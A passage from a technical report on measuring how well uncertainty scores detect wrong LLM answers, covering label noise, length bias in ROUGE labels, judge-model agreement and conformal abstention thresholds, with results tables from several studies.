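where $a$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the labeller gets a tenth of each wrong. Then $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, and a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for this balanced case.

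The same kind of error distorts the AUC more when right answers are rare. Suppose only 10 of 200 answers are right, and the labeller has a 5% error rate on both right and wrong answers. It will mark about 19 answers as right, and half of those will be wrong. A true AUC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.65.

Random errors should not change which detector comes first in a large test, since the factor $a + b - 1$ is the same for every detector, but they can in a small one. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the worst case can be severe however good the detector is. The five answers from the start of this report, with true answers at -0.1, -0.3 and -0.9 and false ones at -0.5 and -1.2, give an AUC of 0.83. If the labeller wrongly marks the true answer at -0.9 as false, the AUC rises to 1, but if the labeller instead mislabels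 the one at -0.1, it falls to 0.5.

### When the labeller and the score both depend on length

A more serious problem arises when the same property of an answer affects both its label and its score. Suppose a model answers six questions whose reference answers are each one word long, and it gives every word in its answers a probability of 0.9, so the sequence likelihood depends only on length. ROUGE-L labels the answers, with a threshold of 0.3.

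| Words in the answer | Really right? | Overlap score | Label | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | Right | 0.90 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.50 | Right | 0.73 |
| 4 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.66 |
| 7 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.48 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.20 | Wrong | 0.39 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.15 | Wrong | 0.28 |

Four of the answers are actually right and two are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher likelihood in four of these pairs, so the true AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. But the labels mark only the two shortest answers as right. Those two have the highest likelihoods, so the measured AUC is 1.

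The error can also lower the AUC. If the score rose with length, as normalised likelihood did in Vashurin and colleagues' translation tests, the same labels would give it an AUC of 0.

Properties other than length can also affect both the detector's score and the correctness label. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could lower both an answer's probability and its overlap with the reference. Using one model as both detector and judge could similarly distort the AUC, because the model may make the same mistake in both roles.

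### How the labeller changes the ranking

Santilli and colleagues tested this with four models of about 7 billion parameters, which answered questions from four datasets in full sentences. They compared eight uncertainty methods using seven labellers, some at several thresholds. They also used answer length as a baseline.

The ranking of the methods changed with the labeller. Length alone was competitive under most overlap labellers and under the sentence-embedding labellers, but ranked last when judge models did the labelling.

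Answer length explains much of this. Longer answers had lower sequence likelihoods (a correlation of -0.9) and were less likely to be marked correct by ROUGE-L (-0.5 to -0.7, depending on the threshold). The judge model's labels barely correlated with length. Normalised likelihood rose slightly with length (0.3), so labels based on word overlap, such as ROUGE-L's, tend to make normalised likelihood look worse and raw likelihood look better.

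This weakens some of the evidence against dividing by length. Santilli and colleagues think it may explain why the raw likelihood ranked so highly in one earlier benchmark. It doesn't explain the raw likelihood's lead on full sentences in Aichberger and colleagues' tests, because a judge model graded those answers.

To find out which labellers to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance.

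| Labeller | Agreement with each human rater |
|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 72B as judge | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to check consistency | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | 0 |

They recommend judge models, provided researchers check them against human judgments on each new task. Using only the recall part of ROUGE-L removes the length bias, but a model could then get credit for listing several answers when only one is right.

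### Perplexity under two labellers

Janiak and colleagues measured how much published AUCs might change with a better labeller. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD as briefly as possible. They calculated each detector's AUC twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 to label the answers and once using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the AUCs for perplexity and answer length on two of the datasets.

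| Model and questions | Perplexity, overlap labels | Perplexity, judge labels | Length, overlap labels | Length, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The paper's headline result is that AUCs fall by up to 45.9% when the judge replaces the overlap score. That figure comes from Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUC for perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the drop by the lower AUC, and dividing by the higher one gives a fall of 31%.

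The overlap score accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers to these questions, while the judge accepted 39.0%. So at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted were wrong under the overlap score. For Llama, perplexity's average AUC over the three datasets hardly changed, from 0.715 to 0.725. No standard amount can therefore be subtracted from an old AUC to correct for overlap labels.

Even with the judge's labels, length beat perplexity for Mistral on both datasets, though not for Llama. Some of this signal is real, since a model that doesn't know the answer may write more. In a separate experiment, a model asked for concise answers got 70% right, and its wrong answers were about twice as long as its right ones. When asked for detailed answers, it got 60% right, and its right and wrong answers had the same average length. So a detector that relies on length could stop working if a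 developer changes the prompt.

The overlap score is also easy to manipulate. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers raised the AUC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information.

Three people marked each of 200 answers from Mistral. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. But the researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both probably look worse here than on ordinary answers.

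The perplexity figures also have problems. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama and -0.42 for Mistral, so labels biased against long answers should raise its AUC for one model and lower it for the other. Yet both AUCs are above 0.7 on NQ-Open. None of the AUCs in the full results is below 0.5, as in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so the researchers may have reversed some scores. Perplexity's AUC for Mistral on SQuAD with overlap labels is also 0.516 in the main results, but the repetition experiment starts at 0.842 on what appears to be the same test. The general finding agrees with Santilli and colleagues' work, but I would not rely on the exact size of the fall.

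### AUCs based on human labels

Ilia and Aziz provide the most direct check on normalised likelihood. They had people mark the answers that four Llama and Qwen models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) gave to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. They then replaced the human labels with automatic ones and recalculated the AUCs of seven uncertainty methods. They called an automatic labeller good if its F1 score against the human labels was above 0.7, and bad if it was below 0.3. Exact matching was one of the bad labellers for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

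Their main results include normalised likelihood for seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set:

| Questions | Model | AUC, human labels | Average change, good labellers | Average change, bad labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen 7B | 0.72 | -0.08 | +0.23 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 0.5B | 0.56 | +0.03 | +0.32 |
| AmbigQA, clear | Llama 3B | 0.79 | -0.02 | +0.11 |
| AmbigQA, clear | Qwen 0.5B | 0.66 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
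| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Llama 3B | 0.66 | -0.05 | -0.15 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Qwen 7B | 0.65 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | Qwen 0.5B | 0.60 | -0.02 | +0.15 |

Bad labellers raised the AUC in six of the seven cases, sometimes enough to make a mediocre detector look excellent. They also tended to lower the AUC of the best detectors. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, the best method under human labels was semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the model's answer. Bad labellers lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.71 and raised that of normalised likelihood from 0.72 to 0.95.

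With good labellers, these AUCs were within 0.08 of those from human labels, but a gap of 0.08 is still enough to change a ranking. Labellers with similar F1 scores could also produce quite different rankings of the detectors. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend comparing the AUCs from a judge's labels with those from human labels, as well as checking how often the judge is right. With only 100 answers per combination, each figure in the table could easily be off by 0.1.

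### Ways to make the tests more reliable

A researcher who can choose the labeller can make almost any detector look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed this by picking the most favourable labeller for each method, which raised perplexity's share of top-three places from 12.5% to 44%, G-NLL's from 37.5% to 69%, and answer length's from 31% to 56%.

With one judge model, the standard deviation of the AUC could reach 0.04, so two runs could easily differ by more than the gap between two detectors. The main proposed remedy is to use several judge models with different prompts, calculate the AUC separately for each, and average the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and going beyond about ten brought little benefit. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

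They also recommend tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code, and tests that need no correctness labels. One of these is the word-shuffling test described earlier. In another, they ask questions that the provided text doesn't answer and check whether uncertainty is higher than for ordinary questions. They combine the results with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each experiment is a game between two detectors, and a detector rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it.

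Researchers can also correct the accuracy a judge reports if they know its error rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. For example, if a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a model whose real accuracy is 40% would score 54%. The same correction doesn't work for the AUC, which also depends on which answers the judge gets wrong.

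Even with good labels, an AUC can be misleading if the prompt contains the right answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found this flaw in four of six popular test sets. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording had an AUC of 0.98 without using the model. On the two sets where models answered freely, the same comparison did no better than guessing. They estimate that the flaw can inflate AUCs by up to 0.43. On RAGTruth, one of the two sets without the flaw, all 22 methods they tested had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. Shapiro and colleagues' network reached 0.71 on the same benchmark, so the poor results may partly reflect the choice of methods or the sample of 500 texts.

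### Five right answers out of 200

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on 200 TriviaQA questions each. An answer counted as right if it matched the reference exactly or shared enough words with it. The table gives AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
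|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised token score | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Word overlap with five samples | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

Of the four detectors, semantic entropy came last for Llama and first for Qwen. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the order of the detectors inverts from one model to the other. But with only four detectors, two random rankings would have a correlation of -0.80 or lower one time in six.

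The AUCs depend on very few right answers. The labeller accepted 12 of Llama's answers as right and 5 of Qwen's. Each of Qwen's five has a fifth of the weight in the AUC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.2. The gap between the best and worst detectors for Qwen is only 0.036. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from resampling the same five answers.

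If the labels are sound, the results suggest that the token score is better than guessing on both models. They can't show which detector is best, whether the token score works better for Qwen than for Llama, or whether the ranking really reverses. They also don't show that simple word overlap is as good as semantic entropy, since intervals this wide would overlap even if one method were much better.

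The correctness labels may be unreliable. Accuracies of 6.0% and 2.5% on TriviaQA are very low, even for small compressed models. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, the judge accepted 71% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Mittal and Mittal's labeller may have rejected many correct answers because they were full sentences. If so, the few answers it accepted would mostly be the shortest, and the AUCs would partly measure how well likelihood separates short answers from long ones.

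Mittal and Mittal noticed a labelling problem on TruthfulQA, where the labeller compared each answer's words with lists of true and false answers. It marked about 60% of answers correct, although published accuracies for models of this size are below 30%. The AUCs were between 0.46 and 0.59, and seven of the eight intervals included 0.5. They attribute the low AUCs to the labeller rather than the detectors.

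I think both are probably responsible. Suppose 30% of the answers were really right, and the labeller accepted all of those and a random half of the wrong ones. By the formula above, the AUC of 0.63 that Li and colleagues found for perplexity on TruthfulQA would then appear as 0.56. But 0.63 was already low, and *The Alignment Tax* (2026) also found a weak signal on this dataset with two different labellers. Replacing word overlap with a judge model raised the measured accuracy from 26% to 55%, but the AUC of the paper's uncertainty score only rose from 0.571 to 0.599.

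### What to check before believing an AUC

How far an AUC can be trusted depends first on how the answers were labelled. An AUC based on exact matching or ROUGE deserves little trust if the model answered in sentences. Labels from a judge model are better, especially if the researchers compared them with human labels on the same task. If the labels give a model an accuracy far from other results for the same model, that suggests the labels are wrong. The labelling of refusals also matters. Janiak and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a hallucination, and with example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions.

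The precision of an AUC depends more on the number of answers in the smaller class than on the total. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.80 from 100 right and 100 wrong answers has a 95% interval of about ±0.06. With 5 right and 195 wrong, the interval is at least ±0.15. A paper that claims one detector is better than another should give an interval for the difference between their AUCs and ideally repeat the test with several judges.

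A published AUC calls for caution if it is reported without a length baseline, which is easy to compute. If token count alone gives a similar AUC, the detector may be measuring little more than output length, and its performance could change with the prompt.

The tests of likelihood in this section used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023 or 2024, so the results may not carry over to larger, newer or closed models. An operator with a different model should test the score on that model's own answers. The test need not be large, because Ilia and Aziz found that 100 human-marked answers for each model and question set were enough to tell good labellers from bad ones.

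## What does a given AUC buy a system that abstains below a threshold?

If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, a system with an AUC of 0.80 has to withhold about half of all its answers to stop four fifths of the errors, and 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often the model is wrong to begin with. It also depends on how many errors are among the most confident answers, which the AUC doesn't measure.

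### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the system should always answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 75%, and if the penalty is nine times the reward, only when that probability is above 90%.

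Abstaining can also be worth something, for instance if the system then runs a search or passes the question to a person. If abstaining scores $v$ points, the threshold rises to $(c+v)/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$ and $v = 0.4$, it rises from 75% to 85%.

### Turning the score into a chance of being right

The rule needs the probability that an answer is right, and normalised likelihood isn't that probability. Answers whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.70 might be right 90% of the time on easy trivia but 30% on hard medical questions.

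A set of answers already marked right or wrong can be used to estimate the chance that a new answer with a given score is right. The simplest method is to sort 1,000 marked answers by score, divide them into ten groups of 100, and use the share of right answers in each group as the estimate for new answers with similar scores. These estimates are rough. If 75 of the 100 answers in a group are right, the true chance could easily be from 66% to 83%.

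Logistic regression uses the marked answers more efficiently by fitting a smooth curve to all of them:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

Here $s$ is the normalised log-likelihood, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. Suppose $a = 2.5$ and $b = 4$. An answer with a score of -0.1 then has an 89% chance of being right, and one with a score of -0.5 has a 62% chance. An operator who needs every answer given to have at least a 75% chance of being right would set the threshold at -0.35, and one who needs 90% would set it at about -0.08.

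The operator can use this recalibration to choose the threshold, but it doesn't change the AUC as long as $b$ is positive. If the score is uninformative, $b$ is near zero and every answer gets about the same chance, so the system should answer either every question or none.

### A thousand answers, 300 of them wrong

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Suppose also that the scores of the right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but the wrong answers have a lower mean. If the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. AUCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 correspond to gaps of 0.74, 1.19 and 1.81 standard deviations.

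An operator sets the threshold to catch 80% of the errors, so the system still gives 60 wrong answers in each case. The AUC determines how many right answers it withholds.

| AUC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 322 | 378 | 38% | 16% |
| 0.80 | 445 | 255 | 51% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 584 | 116 | 64% | 9% |

With an AUC of 0.70, the system withholds more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down from 30% to 16%. If it chose which answers to withhold at random (an AUC of 0.5), it would answer 20% of questions and its error rate would stay at 30%.

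Catching 80% of errors is an arbitrary target, so the next table sets the threshold with the cost rule instead. Each cell shows the coverage, the error rate among the answers given, and the total points.

| Cost of a wrong answer | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.90 | Answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89%, 26%, 420 points | 80%, 21%, 469 points | 74%, 13%, 542 points | 400 points |
| 3 | 43%, 17%, 144 points | 52%, 12%, 266 points | 59%, 8%, 412 points | -200 points |
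| 9 | 6%, 8%, 13 points | 22%, 6%, 93 points | 41%, 4%, 262 points | -2,000 points |

When a wrong answer loses 1 point, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 adds 20 points to the 400 that the model would earn by always answering. When a wrong answer loses 9, the same detector lets the system answer about one question in eighteen, which is hardly better than switching the system off. A detector of this quality is most useful when the penalty is between these extremes. In the tests with human labels, normalised likelihood had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.79, so the column for 0.80 is close to the best an operator should expect.

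The penalty for a wrong answer sets the minimum chance of being right that each answer must have, so the average answer given is better than that minimum. With a penalty of 3, the system gives any answer that has at least a 75% chance of being right, but at an AUC of 0.80 only 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. If an operator loosened the threshold until 25% were wrong, the system would give many answers that lose points on average.

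### When errors are rare

The same AUC gives much lower precision when errors are rare. The table shows what share of the withheld answers are wrong when the threshold catches 80% of errors.

| Share of all answers that are wrong | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 67% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 35% |
| 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% |

Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong and the AUC is 0.80. A threshold that stops 16 of them also withholds 356 right answers. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 22 times as much harm as a right answer does good. So the fewer wrong answers a model gives, the harder it is to justify abstaining with the same detector. When wrong answers are this rare, rewriting the answer, running a search or adding a warning may make more sense than withholding it, because each does less damage to a right answer.

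### Summarising the whole curve

The risk-coverage curve shows an operator the error rate at any chosen coverage. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average error rate across all coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

The five answers from the start of this report had scores of -0.1, -0.3, -0.5, -0.9 and -1.2, and the third and fifth were wrong. As the system goes from giving only the highest-scoring answer to giving all five, its error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers last, giving error rates of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13.

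Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if some answers are wrong, so a weaker model tends to have a higher AURC whatever the detector. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts the perfect ranking's figure and is 0.067 here. The prediction-rejection ratio, which Vashurin and colleagues used for translations, also allows for the result of random rejection:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

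Each $A$ is the area under a curve showing the average quality of the remaining outputs. If quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the three areas in the example are 0.803, 0.6 and 0.87, and the ratio is 0.75. Unlike the AUC, this ratio also works for outputs with graded quality, such as translations.

All of these measures average over coverage levels, including some that nobody may want to use. A detector can perform very well at 90% coverage and still leave an error rate of 25%, which does not help a hospital that needs an error rate below 5%.

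### Two detectors with the same AUC

Assuming bell curves makes abstention look better than it often is, because the error rate then falls towards zero as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose instead that 60 of the 300 wrong answers are confidently wrong and have the same distribution of scores as the right answers. The other 240 follow a bell curve with a lower centre, chosen to keep the overall AUC at 0.80.

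| Coverage | Error rate, all errors on one bell curve | Error rate, a fifth of errors confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 8% |

The two detectors perform equally well at half coverage. But however many questions the second refuses, at least 7.9% of the answers it lets through will be wrong (60 for every 700 right ones). An operator with a target error rate of 5% could therefore use only the first detector, and the AUC does not reflect this difference.

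Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found floors of this kind in practice. They tested four small instruction-tuned or chat models on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. Each model answered each question once at a low temperature, and a judge model marked that answer. The model then answered ten more times at a higher temperature for semantic entropy. They used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to choose thresholds, and 15% for the final test.

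One of their scores, Sequence NLL, is the average negative log-likelihood per token, so it ranks answers exactly as normalised likelihood does. They also trained a probe on the model's activations from before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. They then used logistic regression to combine the probe with each of the other scores. The table gives the AUCs on TriviaQA.

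| Model | Accuracy | Normalised likelihood | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe and likelihood | Probe and semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.796 |

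Normalised likelihood was useless for Gemma and fairly good for Ministral, and semantic entropy was better for all four models. Likelihood did much better in the 2026 comparisons on short factual questions, where it roughly matched methods that sample several answers. With only 150 test questions per model, each AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.045. That is too small to explain most of the gaps in the table, so differences in prompts, models or marking must account for much of the disagreement.

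On BioASQ, the AUC of likelihood ranged from 0.647 to 0.681 and that of semantic entropy from 0.717 to 0.811. On MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right, likelihood ranged from 0.551 to 0.690 and semantic entropy from 0.648 to 0.772.

Adding the probe raised the AUC of likelihood in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the combined AUC was never more than 0.015 away from that of the probe alone. This suggests that the improvement over likelihood came almost entirely from the probe, although Phillips and colleagues take the success of their combined scores as evidence that the two kinds of signal complement each other. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUC of semantic entropy in only five of the twelve cases.

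### The floor under the error rate

The case for the probe is stronger at low error rates. On BioASQ, where Ministral got half of the questions wrong, semantic entropy had the highest AUC, at 0.811, but neither it nor likelihood could bring the error rate below 15% without refusing almost every question. Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the AUC to 0.791, but it lowered the error rate the system could reach without refusing almost everything, and improved the E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114. An operator who needed a low error rate and chose a detector by AUC would have picked the wrong one.

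Ties explain part of the floor under semantic entropy. Qwen's answers to many TriviaQA questions had zero entropy, and some were wrong. No threshold can separate these answers, so the system must accept all of them or none. Normalised likelihood rarely produces ties, but that doesn't help if the model's most confident errors score as high as its correct answers.

Phillips and colleagues also checked whether a threshold that met a target error rate on one set of questions met it on another. They measured the average gap between the target and the actual error rate for targets between 5% and 30%. On TriviaQA, the gap for likelihood was 3 percentage points with Ministral, as good as any method in the test, but 18 with Llama, 27 with Qwen and 28 with Gemma. The probe's gaps were 4 to 7 points.

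The largest gaps can be misleading because, if the system answered nothing, the researchers used the error rate of answering everything. This rule alone would produce a gap of about 27 points for Gemma, so its 28-point gap probably means that no useful threshold existed, rather than that users would have received unexpectedly bad answers.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

An operator can try every threshold on a sample of answers marked right or wrong and keep the loosest one that meets a target error rate. But the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. Even without systematic bias, the error rate on new questions would exceed the target about half the time. Conformal abstention adds a small safety margin to give a mathematical guarantee on the error rate.

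Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, start with $n$ questions whose right answers they know. For each threshold, they count the questions on which the system would answer and be wrong. They then pick the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate. With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set.

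The guarantee comes from counting the new question together with the 99. If the new question is the same kind of question as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. A threshold that allows at most 10 wrong answers among the 100 therefore gives the new question at most a 10% chance of being one of those answered wrongly. Because the new answer might be wrong, the threshold can allow only nine errors among the 99.

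The argument requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 was equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed pool of questions satisfy this. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the system then has to abstain more often. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies the same method to votes among several chains of reasoning.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular set can still be too loose. A guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration sets needs a larger margin. With 100 questions, a standard bound adds 0.12 to the measured rate, which would make a 10% limit impossible to meet, while the average guarantee adds about 0.01. With 1,000 questions, the margins are 0.04 and about 0.001.

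### Wrong answers as a share of what?

The 10% limit is a percentage of all questions, including those the system declines. In the example with 1,000 questions and 300 errors, it allows 100 wrong answers. At an AUC of 0.80 the system would give 643 answers, and 16% of them would be wrong. A user who sees only the answers may care more about the 16%.

The same difference appears in the experiments, which used Google's Gemini Pro. TriviaQA questions need short answers, while Temporal Sequences questions, which are about when a person could have visited a place, often get long ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared the log-probability of the greedy answer with the expected match count, which is the model's own estimate of how many of ten sampled answers agree with the greedy one. They didn't divide the log-probability by length because the normalised version never did better in their experiments.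 The last column of the table is their average rate of wrong answers divided by their average coverage.

| Questions and limit | Score | Abstained | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 22% | 8.4% | 11% |
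| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 12% | 8.2% | 9% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |

Both scores met the guaranteed limit on average. Log-probability was the better score for short answers but much worse for long ones, where its abstention rate was nearly double that of the other score. But on TriviaQA, 14% or 20% of the answers the system gave were wrong, even with a guaranteed limit of 10%.

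A simpler score, which counted matching answers one by one, made the system refuse every TriviaQA question at the 10% limit. Evidently more than a tenth of all the questions drew a wrong answer that all ten samples agreed with. Ties were again the problem, because these wrong answers all had the highest possible score, ten matches out of ten, and even the strictest threshold accepted them.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, approach the problem from the other side. The operator chooses what share of questions to answer, and the method gives a lower limit on the chance that an answer is right. If the operator wants to answer half of the questions, the threshold goes at the median perplexity of the calibration set. The lower limit then follows from Bayes' rule:

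$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \geq \frac{\text{share of right answers kept} \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{share of questions answered}}$$

The full version includes small corrections for the size of the calibration set. In the running example, where the AUC is 0.80, a system that answers half of the questions keeps 63% of its right answers. If its accuracy would be 70% when answering every question, the limit on its accuracy for the half it answers is 0.63 × 0.70 / 0.50, or 88%.

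This is the figure a user needs, but the guarantee is weaker than it appears because the formula uses accuracy on the calibration set in place of the unknown true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the two could easily differ by 9 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues found that perplexity had an AUC of 0.53 on Gemma 3 4B's answers to mathematics problems, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.68 to 0.71 on four other sets of questions. So the AUC of 0.504 that Phillips and colleagues found for Gemma on TriviaQA isn't typical of likelihood on this model. A calibrator that Xu and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.86. Better scores raise the share of right answers kept, which raises the limit.

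### Controlling the error rate among the answers given

Bounding the error rate among the answers given is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. In the five-answer example, going from four answers to three removes a correct one and raises the error rate from 25% to 33%. The simple conformal argument doesn't apply here because it requires an error rate that never rises with the threshold.

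*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier method that turns the target error rate into a running total. With a target of 20%, each wrong answer given adds 0.8 and each right one subtracts 0.2. The error rate among the answers given is at or below 20% exactly when the total is zero or less, so four right answers offset each wrong one.

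The earlier method picks the loosest threshold for which the total on the calibration set is -1 or less. Wang and colleagues constructed a case with 25 calibration questions in which this rule has an error rate of 20.8% instead of 20%. Their own method uses separate labelled questions to certify a safe threshold with 95% confidence, then loosens it by a limited number of answers.

They scored TriviaQA answers by average negative log-likelihood per token, so this is a direct test of abstention by normalised likelihood. The target was 20%, and the results are averages over 100 random splits of the questions.

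| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, earlier method | Error rate | Coverage, certified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 37% | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50% | 39% | 20% | 23% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61% | 64% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

The bell curves predict similar results for the earlier method. For a model that is right half the time, they predict 33% coverage at an AUC of 0.80 and 42% at 0.84. Qwen3 32B's actual coverage was 39%.

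The certificate reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's coverage from 35% to almost nothing, although the earlier method's error rates were already within a quarter of a point of the target on average. Part of this loss is due to the particular certificate used. Learn then Test, an established alternative with a somewhat different guarantee, kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons across three datasets and five targets.

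On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the same models had a certified coverage of 61% to 78% at the same target. The score there was the entropy over the answer options. The AUCs on the two datasets overlapped, all between 0.79 and 0.85, so better ranking can't be the main reason for the higher coverage. The models got 78% to 84% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, so they were close to the target before abstaining.

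The starting error rate sets a limit that no detector can beat. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and the target is $\alpha$, a perfect detector would withhold only wrong answers, and it would have to withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the total. For a model that is wrong half of the time and has a target of 20%, this is 37.5%. A better model may therefore do more for coverage than a better detector.

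A threshold that meets the target on average also admits some unreliable answers. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5 32B, loosening the certified threshold added about ten answers per 100 questions, and 23% of these extra answers were wrong. The overall error rate was still only 8%, because the more confident answers were wrong less often. By the cost rule, the extra answers are worth giving only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3.3 times the reward for a right one.

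### How many marked answers, and from where?

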